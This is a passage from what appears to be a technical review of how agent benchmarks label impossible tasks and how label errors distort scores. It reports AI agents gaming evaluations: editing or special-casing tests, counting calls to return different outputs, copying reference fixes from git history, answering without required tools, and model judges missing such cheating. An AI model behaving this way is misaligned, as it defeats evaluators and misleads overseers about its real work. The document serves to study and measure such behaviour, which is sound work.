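All of the larger audits here used failures to choose what to examine. This is a sensible way to find impossible tasks, because an honest agent cannot pass one, but it only partly corrects estimates of an agent's true success rate. Dong and colleagues and Gan and colleagues could find successes wrongly recorded as failures but not the reverse, so their corrections could only raise a score.

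Suppose *s* is the recorded success rate, *a* is the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and *b* is the share of recorded successes that were really failures. The true success rate is then

*s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

An audit of failures estimates *a* but not *b*. The two errors cancel when *b* = *a*(1 − *s*)/*s*. The table uses 10% for *a*, which is roughly what both web audits found.

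| Recorded success rate | Points added by correcting failures | Share of wrong passes that would cancel the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 23% |
| 50% | 5 | 10% |
| 80% | 2 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1% |

Almost a quarter of the successes recorded in the WebArena Lite audit would have to be wrong to cancel the upward correction to the agent's score. That seems unlikely, so the agent probably did better than the checker recorded. For an agent that scores 80%, one wrong pass in forty would be enough to cancel the correction. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is about 80%, and engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of its tasks checked too little. Not every pass on those tasks is wrong, but a leading model's corrected score could easily be lower than its recorded score.

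Wrong passes can also come from faults in the environment. In mid-June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history. Such runs pass the tests, so an auditor who reads only failed runs will miss them.

Audits that read only failed runs can also miss tasks that a benchmark wrongly labels infeasible. An agent that completes such a task fails, because the checker accepts only a declaration that the task is impossible, and an auditor may notice the mistake. But if an agent gives up without trying, it passes, and auditors of failures don't read its run. If most agents give up, the benchmark will record a high success rate on the task, and the audit will include few runs that could reveal the error.

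## How are deliberately impossible tasks made, and are they really impossible?

Audits of failed runs rarely expose a task wrongly labelled infeasible, so the label has to be right when the builders create the task. Builders of web and desktop benchmarks have mostly written such tasks by hand, starting from requests that a website or program cannot fulfil. A newer method starts from a task that agents can do and removes something it needs. (Some builders of coding benchmarks instead change the tests to contradict the instruction, mainly to catch agents that cheat.)

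### Requests that WebArena's websites cannot fulfil

Zhou and colleagues borrowed the idea of impossible tasks for WebArena from research on question answering, where some test sets include questions that cannot be answered from the supplied text. They wrote requests that fail because the site lacks the necessary information or function, or because the user lacks permission. One request is for the contact number of OneStopShop, WebArena's online shop, which does not publish one. The correct response is "N/A".

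Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of these tasks there are, but the success rates they report imply 36 out of 812 (4.4%). An agent that answered "N/A" to everything without opening a page would have scored 4.4%, close to the 5.05% of the weakest model they tested.

Some of these labels are easier to confirm than others. The builders assigned the user's permissions, so they know what the user may do. Anyone can check a site's menus for a missing function. Confirming that information is missing requires searching the whole site, and the shop has about 90,000 products. Two people annotated each question that asks for information, and a third settled disagreements, so these labels largely depend on people searching and finding nothing. The builders host the sites, so they could also search the databases directly, which would give stronger evidence.

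The prompt included an instruction to answer "N/A" if the agent believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Zhou and colleagues then removed it and ran GPT-4 again. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| GPT-4's prompt | Infeasible tasks handled correctly (of 36) | Feasible tasks solved (of 776) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
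| With the sentence | 28 | 67 | 11.7% |
| Without the sentence | 16 | 101 | 14.4% |

With the sentence in its prompt, GPT-4 got 12 more infeasible tasks right and 34 fewer feasible ones. It could still distinguish the two kinds to some extent. If it had declared 54.9% of all tasks impossible at random, it would have been right on about 20 of the 36 infeasible tasks, but it was right on 28. These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much one line of a prompt can change success rates on both kinds of task.

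### Features that do not exist in OSWorld

*OSWorld* takes its tasks from forums, tutorials and other sources where people ask how to do things on a computer. It reports that 30 of its 369 tasks (8.1%) are infeasible because users had asked for features that the software no longer has or never had. For each task, two people who had not written it checked for feasibility and ambiguity.

An agent declares a task infeasible with a special action called FAIL. On an infeasible task, it gets full marks for choosing FAIL and nothing otherwise. An agent that always chose FAIL immediately would have scored 8.1%, beating 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input format that *OSWorld* originally reported. Some agents did tend to choose FAIL, including Gemini-Pro when it received only screenshots, and *OSWorld* acknowledges that this produced undeserved successes on infeasible tasks.

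The builders later found some of the labels were wrong. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the group behind OSWorld spent about two months working through some 300 reported problems. One task, which the builders had marked infeasible, asked for a background change in the code editor VS Code that the editor's own settings do not allow. Agents found they could do it by installing an extension. In other tasks, the builders had assumed the agent would use a single program and had overlooked solutions that combined several.

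These mistakes are understandable because an OSWorld agent controls a whole computer. Epoch AI notes that the machines are connected to the internet, and that some agents installed Python packages even though their developers had given them no tool for running code. To confirm that a feature is missing, a reviewer has to consider everything the agent could download as well as the program's menus.

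XLANG Lab dealt with much of this by narrowing instructions, for example by adding "using only built-in features" or forbidding the agent from opening a separate browser. These restrictions work like the phrase "through the hotel's website" in the hotel example. The agent can still install an extension, but that no longer satisfies the instruction, so the reviewer only has to check the features of one program.

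The scope of an instruction alone can determine whether a task is labelled possible. An agent can download an image, but not within the image editor GIMP, and XLANG Lab found that some instructions were unclear about which was required. Another task was to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth was unavailable. An agent could reasonably report that the request was impossible or that Bluetooth was already off.

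### What WebArena Verified changed

Neither WebArena's "N/A" nor OSWorld's FAIL requires the agent to give a reason, so an agent that gives up because it cannot find the search box gets the same credit as one that establishes that the shop has no contact number.

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this as part of a wider repair. The team audited all 812 tasks, corrected faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. They report that, for the one agent they tested, about 11% fewer successes were wrongly marked as failures. This figure covers the whole benchmark, not only its infeasible tasks.

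WebArena-Verified also replaced "N/A" with named error statuses. Its documentation, ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, lists five: action not allowed, permission denied, not found, data validation error and unknown error. The agent must choose a status and state whether the task was to retrieve information, change something or navigate to a page. It can add an explanation, but in the documentation's worked example the checker compares only the task type, the status and the retrieved data.

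A named status makes the label easier to audit because the reviewer knows what to confirm. For "permission denied", the reviewer checks the user's role, and for "not found", they search for the record. Named statuses also reduce the credit for giving up, though perhaps not by much, since an agent that gets lost is quite likely to report "not found". But they may create new disputes. If a shop has no function for merging two orders, an agent might reasonably report "action not allowed" or "not found", and the checker may accept only one.

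### How FeasiGen removes the tools a task needs

Writing infeasible tasks by hand is slow, and WebArena and OSWorld each have only a few dozen. FeasiGen, a pipeline from Cheng and colleagues (2026), automatically turns existing tasks into infeasible ones. It uses four benchmarks in which the agent calls functions from a fixed list: BFCL, StableToolBench, API-Bank and τ-bench.

The pipeline runs OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on each original task. It keeps the successful runs and finds the tools that all of them used, which Cheng and colleagues call the critical tools. It then removes them from the tool list and labels the resulting task infeasible.

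| Source benchmark | Original tasks | Infeasible tasks made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1,453 | 445 | 31% |
| StableToolBench | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| API-Bank | 209 | 184 | 88% |
| τ-bench | 165 | 107 | 65% |
| Total | 2,327 | 1,036 | 45% |

Cheng and colleagues say that they kept a task only if all three models completed it and used the same critical tools. Tasks that at least one model failed, or whose successful runs had no tool in common, therefore have no infeasible version.

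This is clearly better than removing tools at random, because an agent may never have needed a randomly chosen tool. But the shared tools are only the ones that three models happened to use, so the method can still fail. Suppose a user asks how many euros 250 dollars would buy today, and the agent has a currency converter, an exchange rate table, a calculator and a calendar.

| Run | Tools used |
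|---|---|
| Model A | Currency converter |
| Model B | Calendar, currency converter |
| Model C | Currency converter, exchange rate table |
| Tools in common | Currency converter |

FeasiGen would remove the currency converter and label the task infeasible. But the agent can still read the exchange rate from the table and multiply it by 250 on the calculator. If it does, the benchmark counts this as a failure to recognize an impossible task.

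Removing a set of tools makes a task infeasible only if every successful route uses at least one of them. The three recorded routes meet this condition because the removed tools are ones they all share, but an unrecorded route may not. If a fourth run had used the exchange rate table and the calculator, the runs would have had no tool in common, and the pipeline would not have created the faulty task. More runs help, especially by agents that work in different ways, because three strong models are likely to choose the most direct tool, just as people with similar training tend to fail the same tasks.

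Restoring the missing tool is not a sufficient test either. All three models would succeed again with the currency converter back on the list, but this would show only that the tool is enough to complete the task, not that the agent needs it.

### What the human check found

Cheng and colleagues checked a sample of 283 of the 1,036 tasks, drawn from the four benchmarks in proportion to their size. Two annotators with experience building tool-using agents separately judged, for each task, whether any remaining tool could do the job of the removed ones. They then discussed the 12 tasks on which they disagreed.

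They confirmed 268 of the 283 tasks (94.7%) as infeasible. The 95% interval for the whole set is 91.4% to 96.8%, so probably between 33 and 89 of the 1,036 tasks are mislabeled, with a best estimate of about 55. The rate was similar in all four benchmarks, from 93.3% in τ-bench to 96.0% in API-Bank.

The annotators found a substitute for the missing tool in 8 of the 15 rejected tasks, such as the encyclopedia and search engine that could replace the missing dictionary. In 2 others, both from τ-bench, the user's request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. One of these tasks lacked the function for finding a customer's ID from an e-mail address, but the customer had already given the ID. The annotators recorded no clear reason for the remaining 5.

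The annotators agreed on 95.8% of the tasks, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.66. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for chance agreement. Its formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both annotators accepted about 93% of the tasks. Two people who each accepted 93% of tasks at random would agree about 87.5% of the time, almost always because both had accepted. That leaves 12.5 points in which the annotators could do better than chance, and they achieved 8.3 of them, which gives 0.66.

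The published figures fit a sample in which both annotators accepted 258 tasks, both rejected 13 and they split on 12. They agreed on only about half of the 25 tasks that at least one of them rejected. Raw agreement is high mostly because many cases were easy, while kappa is lower because it was hard to decide whether another tool was a real substitute. Cheng and colleagues also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. This measure estimates much less chance agreement than kappa does when one answer is very common.

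The 12 disputed cases have a modest effect on the result. The share of wrong labels in the sample would rise from 5.3% to 8.8% if all of them were mislabelled and fall to 4.6% if none were.

A more serious limit is that both annotators judged the tasks only by reading them. The published interval accounts for sampling error but not for ways to complete a task that neither annotator thought of, and the VS Code extensions case shows that careful people do overlook them. The sample also contained only tasks that the pipeline had labelled infeasible, so an annotator who expected that answer had little reason to question it. It would have helped to have a person or a strong agent try to complete a few dozen of the confirmed tasks with the remaining tools.

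### How often nine models continued

Cheng and colleagues then gave the infeasible tasks to nine models. They prompted each model to judge first whether the available tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply with the word STOP and what was missing. They also counted a run as stopping if the model made this clear in other words, for example by replying that the task could not be completed with the available tools. Every other run counted towards the model's false continue rate.

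| Model | BFCL | StableToolBench | API-Bank | τ-bench | Average of the four | All 1,036 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 13.0% | 21.7% | 35.5% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.8% | 31.0% | 15.2% | 25.2% | 24.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 67.3% | 44.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 40.7% | 55.4% | 93.5% | 54.6% | 43.6% |
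| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.4% | 44.3% | 48.9% | 99.1% | 55.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 38.4% | 47.7% | 59.2% | 86.0% | 57.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.8% | 61.7% | 53.3% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.7% | 68.7% | 79.9% | 97.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |

The last column is calculated from the others and gives every task equal weight. The published average gives every benchmark equal weight, so the 107 tasks from τ-bench count as much as the 445 from BFCL. This raises the rates of models that did badly on τ-bench. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which stopped on only one of those 107 tasks, the difference is 11 points. The models rank in the same order either way.

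The differences between models are much larger than the likely error in the labels. One model continued on 21.5% of the tasks and another on 65.4%, and mislabeling about 5% of the tasks as impossible would not explain that gap. A run counts as a false continue even if the model reaches a correct answer, which Cheng and colleagues report happens often.

The researchers also tested pairs of models in which a planner first lists the steps and an executor then calls the tools. These pairs had average false continue rates between 2.6% and 19.6%, far below those of most single models. That may be because the planner compares the steps with the list of tools before execution starts. But the researchers ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks. A planner that stops too readily would also get a low rate, so the pairs need to be tested on feasible tasks as well.

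### Why removing tools works only with a closed list

Cheng and colleagues limit their method to fixed lists of tools because an annotator can then judge a FeasiGen task by going through the few tools that remain. In the currency example, an agent with a command line could download the exchange rate and do the multiplication itself, even if the builder had removed the converter, the table and the calculator.

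Removing a specialised tool from a fixed list may not make a task impossible if a general tool remains. A search engine, for example, can answer many of the questions that a dictionary, a weather service or a currency converter would answer. This risk fits the kind of error that the annotators found most often.

A model may also be able to complete a task from its own knowledge, which no list includes. For example, it may know what a word means without a dictionary. The prompt forbids models to replace missing tools with what they know, since many of the tasks would otherwise be feasible for a well-informed model. It also forbids workarounds that use unrelated tools, which makes some cases ambiguous. The annotators accepted a search engine as a substitute for a dictionary, but a cautious model might regard the same step as a forbidden workaround and stop. Its decision would then match the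 benchmark's label but not the annotators' judgment.

### The original tasks do not become verified

Measuring both kinds of error also requires feasible tasks, and the original tasks seem an obvious source. Cheng and colleagues treat all 2,327 originals as feasible when they calculate success rates. They also combine both halves into a single score, in which stopping on any original task counts as an error.

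Their construction provides evidence for only some of those labels. If a model completed an original task properly, its run shows that the task was feasible with the full list of tools. The other 1,291 tasks have no infeasible version, and the pipeline provides no such evidence for them. Many of them may be sound, since one model's failure or a lack of shared tools is little evidence about feasibility, but their labels still depend on whoever built the source benchmark. For example, some of τ-bench's airline customers ask for things that the airline does not allow, so an agent may be right to call such a request impossible and still be marked wrong.

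Even the 1,036 original tasks may not all have three runs that passed the benchmark's own checker. The pipeline was supposed to keep only tasks that GPT-5.5 and two other models had all completed. It kept 107 τ-bench tasks, but in the main results GPT-5.5 solved only 19.4% of the original τ-bench tasks, or about 32. It kept 184 API-Bank tasks, but GPT-5.5 solved about 96. The researchers have not explained the difference. The models may have had several attempts during construction, or the researchers may have used a different prompt or a looser definition of success.

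The cleanest feasible set would contain only original tasks with a confirmed successful run, each paired with its infeasible version, as in the pairs that Liu and colleagues built. But it would probably lack the hard tasks that agents wrongly give up on, as would a set that keeps only the tasks most people solved.

### Proofs that no plan exists

In classical planning, a branch of computer science, researchers can prove that a task is impossible and have a program check the proof. A task consists of a starting state, a goal and a complete list of actions. Each action has conditions for using it and a definite effect on the state. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

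In classical planning, as with agent tasks, success is easy to prove, because anyone can check a plan by carrying out its steps. If the planner reports that no plan exists, the user has to trust that it searched correctly, and a programming error could make it miss a plan. A certificate of unsolvability removes the need for this trust. The planner writes a proof, and a separate, simpler verifier program checks it. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) credits Eriksson, Röger and Helmert with two forms of certificate that cover very different planning methods.

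One way to prove that no plan exists is to describe a set of states that includes the starting state, includes no state that meets the goal, and has no action leading out of it. The agent stays inside this set however many actions it takes, so it never reaches the goal.

The earlier argument about the hotel task without the e-mail client has this form, where the set contains every state in which the database has no reservation for Ana Ruiz.

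1. The starting state belongs to the set, because she has no reservation yet.
2. No state in the set meets the goal, because the goal is a reservation in her name.
3. No action leads out of the set, because the agent can only open pages and follow links, and neither writes to the database.

This proof rules out every sequence of clicks without listing any of them, which three successful runs and two annotators cannot do. The proof also doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

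Such proofs can be very long. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a plan is usually short, while a certificate of unsolvability can in the worst case grow exponentially with the size of the task. A system described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states. In the hotel example, one sentence describes the whole set, but some impossible tasks have no such short description.

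A certificate also depends on the task being described correctly. Wang and Abdulaziz work on planning problems in which actions take time and can overlap. They translate each problem into a different mathematical form, for which a practical method of producing certificates already exists. The certificate proves something about the original problem only if the translation is correct, so they treat the translation's correctness as something to verify.

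For an agent on an open desktop, the main obstacle is describing the environment. Nobody has a complete list of what each click, command and installed program does to an Ubuntu machine connected to the internet. If a simplified description included VS Code's built-in settings but left out extensions, the verifier would accept a proof that the background cannot be changed, even though an extension could change it. On live websites, the description would also go out of date whenever a site changed.

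The instruction is also hard to translate. A planner needs an exact goal, but an agent gets a sentence such as "Switch off Bluetooth." The builder could use the checker's condition as the goal, since it is already exact. But the proof would then show only that the agent cannot satisfy the checker.

Some agent benchmarks are closer to planning problems. In τ-bench, the agent changes an airline's or shop's records by calling a fixed set of functions. For a task that requires such a change, a builder could read the code and list the functions that can write to the fields the checker inspects. If none of these functions remains after the removal, the task is infeasible, regardless of which tools the three models used. This method would not work for tasks that only ask for information, because the agent may find the answer through another tool or already have it. The simulated customer also makes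 the analysis harder, because a language model plays that part and its replies have no fixed list of effects.

Planning research also offers a more useful explanation than simply reporting failure. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes earlier work on "excuses", which are changes to the starting state that would make the problem solvable. An agent that names a missing payment function is giving a similar explanation, and an evaluator can partly test it by adding the function and running the task again. If the agent then succeeds, the task may still have been solvable without the function, as the currency example shows.

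## What does it show when a model solves a task labelled impossible?

A pass on a task labelled impossible shows, by itself, only that the checker accepted the result. Sometimes the pass does disprove the label, as when agents changed the VS Code background by installing an extension. But an agent can also pass a task that is still faulty.

| How the agent passed | What follows for the label | Evidence that supports this explanation |
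|---|---|---|
| It did what the instruction asked | The label is wrong | Reviewers confirm that the work meets the instruction, and other agents can repeat it |
| It remembered a missing detail from training | The task is still underspecified | The model knows the detail without seeing the task |
| It guessed a missing detail | The task is still underspecified | Repeated runs choose different details and pass only now and then |
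| The checker accepted incomplete work | The task is broken because it is too easy to pass | The same work fails a stricter test written from the instruction |
| It took a forbidden shortcut | The label may be right | The run log shows the shortcut, and the pass disappears when the evaluator blocks it |

Reading the run log does not always settle which explanation is right. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, includes an experiment where agents had internet access. Nine language models judged whether the agent had cheated in each run. For the three stronger agents, a majority of the judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. But the judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks.

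### What GPT-5.2 remembered

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 tasks with serious faults, the model solved 38% of those 82 tasks.

One of the 31 was django-14725, a change to the web framework Django. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's release notes list the parameter as new in version 4.1.

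A model might guess a sensible name for a parameter, but it would have no reason to attach a release number to a guess. The release number is good evidence of recall, although the model's reasoning is vaguer than OpenAI's statement that it correctly identified version 4.1. The model's success therefore does not show that an engineer with only the issue and the old code could have passed the tests.

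OpenAI also tested for recall directly. It had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 was given the reference solution, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Each model reproduced either the human fix or the exact wording of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did this for one Django task from its ID alone, and gave the correct line numbers.

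OpenAI does not report how many tasks the models remembered, either overall or among the 31. It says models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, but gives no figures. It quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks, so the other 30 passes could have other causes.

Luck could explain GPT-5.2's 31 passes on the 82 tasks, depending on how many attempts it had. With one attempt per task and a 10% chance of guessing the missing details, it would pass about 8 tasks on average, and 31 passes would be extremely unlikely. But OpenAI does not state how many attempts the model had. If a task counted as solved when any one of five attempts succeeded, a 9% chance per attempt would be enough to produce about 31 passes. OpenAI may also have labelled some solvable tasks impossible.

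Evaluators can also check for recall by comparing passing work with the stored fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test-writing tasks, reports such a comparison and finds no sign that agents had reproduced the fixes word for word. The comparison would expose a copied patch, but it would probably miss a case like django-14725, where GPT-5.2 only had to remember one name and could write the rest of the code itself.

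### More passes than sound tasks on SWE-Bench Pro

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3% of 731 tasks, or about 587 passes. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. If they were right, at least 105 or so of the passes came from broken tasks. If only 200 tasks are broken, as the review by investigator agents concluded, at least 56 or so did.

The real numbers are probably higher, because a model is unlikely to solve every sound task.

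| Share of sound tasks solved | Passes on broken tasks, if 249 are broken | Passes on broken tasks, if 200 are broken |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 105 (42% of them) | 56 (28%) |
| 95% | 129 (52%) | 83 (41%) |
| 90% | 153 (61%) | 109 (55%) |
| 80% | 201 (81%) | 162 (81%) |

In the last row, the model does as well on the broken tasks as on the sound ones.

Some of these passes occurred because the tests check too little, but at least 36 by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents', were on tasks with other faults. If the model solved 95% of the sound tasks, those numbers rise to 60 and 53, about a third of the broken tasks that an honest agent should normally fail.

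An evaluator can test whether a checker is too weak by giving it wrong answers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that produces variants of a patch, sorts them into correct and incorrect ones, and runs the benchmark's tests on both. The tests have a gap if an incorrect variant passes, and they are too strict if a correct one fails.

Some of the remaining passes could come from agents looking up the official fix. The public SWE-Bench Pro containers include the project's later history in git, the program that records code changes, so an agent can display the fix with an ordinary command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing this history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%, GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66 points. Other models' scores hardly changed.

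On 731 tasks, a loss of 3.32 points is about 24 passes and a loss of 6.87 points is about 50. Copying on that scale could account for many of the unexplained passes, but only if the leading model copied as often as these models did and copied on broken tasks, and neither is known. The measurements are also noisy. Opus opened the commit containing the fix in only about 34 tasks, so some of its 50 lost passes probably came from other leaks or ordinary variation between runs.

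The log of an individual run can prove that the agent copied its solution. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a run by GPT-5.6 on a SWE-Bench Pro task from Ansible, a program for managing computers. The agent searched the repository's history for the file it was supposed to write, found the commit that had added it, and displayed the finished file and its tests. It then submitted an almost identical file. An automatic comparison of the two files found 78% overlap in the names used but only 45% similarity in the text, because the agent had reworded the documentation and compacted some of the code. Without the log, an auditor might have taken the file for independent work.

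### FeasiGen's "correctly completed" impossible tasks

Cheng and colleagues also report many passes on impossible tasks. After the pipeline had removed the necessary tools from the 1,036 tasks in FeasiGen, models still "correctly completed" between 223 (GPT-5.5) and 678 (Qwen3.5-9B) of them. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that models have memorised parts of the source benchmarks, and that scores on those benchmarks may therefore overstate what agents can do.

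The counts appear to measure something else, because each one equals the model's false continue rate multiplied by the number of tasks, as GPT-5.5's row shows.

| Source benchmark | Infeasible tasks | GPT-5.5's false continue rate | Rate × tasks | Reported as "correctly completed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 445 | 23.8% | 105.9 | 106 |
| StableToolBench | 300 | 13.0% | 39.0 | 39 |
| API-Bank | 184 | 21.7% | 39.9 | 40 |
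| τ-bench | 107 | 35.5% | 38.0 | 38 |

The same calculation reproduces all 36 counts for the nine models, so the table seems to list every run in which the model did not stop, whether or not its answer was correct.

Two other results in the paper support this reading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 17.0% of the original τ-bench tasks with all the tools available, but the table, taken literally, would mean that it completed 106 of 107 τ-bench tasks after losing the tools it needed. Cheng and colleagues measure how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) each model uses when it continues on an infeasible task, and they define every such run as a failure. If the continued runs had all succeeded, there would have been no failures to measure.

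Wrong labels can't explain all the recorded solutions. The human check of FeasiGen's labels implies that at most about 89 of the 1,036 tasks are mislabelled, well below even the 223 that GPT-5.5 was scored as solving.

Cheng and colleagues manually examined 100 of these runs and found that in 91% the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools, so it was replying from what it already knew or could make up. They do not report how many of the replies were correct, and some replies may not even have attempted the task. They note that some models offered suggestions, such as external services the user could try, and a run like that counts as continuing unless the reply also makes clear that the task cannot be done.

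Cheng and colleagues offer memorisation only as a possible explanation for the 91%, and general knowledge could also be enough for some of the requests. They could run each source benchmark's checker on the replies to find out how many were correct. To separate memory of the benchmark from general knowledge, they would also need a test such as changing the names and numbers in the requests and asking again.

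### Tests that contradict the instruction

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the instruction. In the "one-off" version, one expected value changes, so that a test might require 5 where the instruction implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The agent is told to follow the instruction, and to stop and explain if it finds a faulty test. A pass is therefore supposed to have only one explanation, that the agent broke a rule, so the pass rate serves as a cheating rate.

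Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test suite against the reference solution and the unchanged code, both of which should fail. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off alterations and 3.4% of conflicting ones that either version passed, which left 349 tasks of each kind. They also made 103 tasks of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, but could not check these this way because the puzzles have no stored solutions.

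GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, or counted calls so that the same input gave a different output the second time. In one solution, GPT-5 created a value that compared as equal to any text.

Because every pass supposedly came from cheating, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how well other models detect cheating from a run log. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the agent had justified its code as "backward compatibility". An audit that relies on models to read logs could therefore miss many shortcuts on realistic coding tasks.

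Newer models differ widely. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. For example, one specification says a palindrome checker should ignore punctuation, but a test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or if its code passed the contradictory test.

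| Model | Cheating runs (of 120) | Cheating runs in which the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

The agents rarely passed by accident. In 97% of the cheating runs, two model judges both found evidence in the agent's reasoning that it had recognised the conflict.

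### How the wording changes what a pass means

Ozer and Nti told agents to implement the specification and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, without saying which took priority. When they added that the specification takes priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and report it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. The original cheating rates therefore show how each model resolves an ambiguous instruction, not that it will ignore a clear one.

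The added sentence also changes whether the task is feasible. An agent cannot follow the specification and pass all five tests, but it can follow the specification, leave one test failing and explain why.

Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect on the conflicting puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated in 92% of runs with loose wording and 1% with the strictest. Wording mattered less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where loosening the prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%. Letting the agent hand the task back to a person had a larger effect there, cutting the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

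### Does every pass on ImpossibleBench break the instruction?

The validity check shows that the reference solution and the unchanged code both fail, but not that every honest solution fails. One of the paper's own examples, astropy-14096, looks passable. In it, a user complains that when code inside a property asks for a missing attribute, the error message misleadingly names the property instead of the attribute. The altered tests require an error that matches `random_attr`, the missing attribute, and also one that matches `prop`, the property. The testing tool only checks that each text appears somewhere in the message, so a message that named the missing attribute and mentioned the property where the problem arose would pass both tests and arguably resolve the user's complaint.

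*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) examined 349 one-off tasks made in the same way, probably the same set. It found that in 251 tasks the altered test concerns behaviour the issue specifies, in 47 it concerns closely related behaviour, and in 51 (15%) it concerns behaviour the issue never mentions. In sympy-13031, the issue is about stacking matrices that have no rows or columns, but the altered test changes one entry in a matrix multiplication from 6 to 8. An agent that passes this test has broken multiplication, which no user would want, but it has not contradicted the issue.

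GPT-5's pass rate stays high if the 51 tasks are left out. Its 76% is about 265 passes. Its rate on the other 298 tasks would be 72% if it passed all 51, and 89% if it passed none of them. Biyani and Dvijotham report a cheating rate of 81% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

They also try to prove the conflict before any agent attempts the task. A model turns the issue into an exact specification without seeing the tests, and in a separate step it translates the tests into the same formal language. A program called Lean then checks a proof that no implementation *f* can satisfy both:

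¬∃*f* : Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)

In django-14373, for example, the issue requires four-digit years, so the specification formats year 1 as "0001". The altered test requires "001", and Lean confirms that the two cannot both hold.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the method produced such a proof for 51.1% of the altered tasks and wrongly reported a conflict in 6.0% of the unaltered versions. Like the certificates in classical planning, each proof covers only the formal translation of the task. One annotator experienced with Lean examined 60 of the proofs and judged 52 faithful to the original task, 2 weak and 6 spurious.

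The method also certified a conflict in 32% of the tasks whose altered test concerns something the issue never mentions. An accurate specification of the issue alone could not establish a conflict in those cases, so the model must have added requirements from the surrounding code or from its own knowledge. Biyani and Dvijotham tried the method on 22 real contradictions between tests and intended behaviour, collected from GitHub projects in 2026. It proved 8 of them, found a ninth by running the specification, wrongly found no conflict in one and was inconclusive on the other 12.

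## How do wrong labels distort measured over- and under-declaration?

If a benchmark labels an impossible task feasible, it counts an agent that correctly stops as over-declaring. An agent that completes a task wrongly labelled infeasible is counted as under-declaring. An evaluator who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can calculate how far these cases shift the two rates.

### The two formulas

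Let *a* be an agent's true over-declaration rate and *u* its true under-declaration rate, meaning the rates it would have if every label were right. Let ε be the share of tasks labelled feasible that are actually infeasible, and δ the share of tasks labelled infeasible that are actually feasible.

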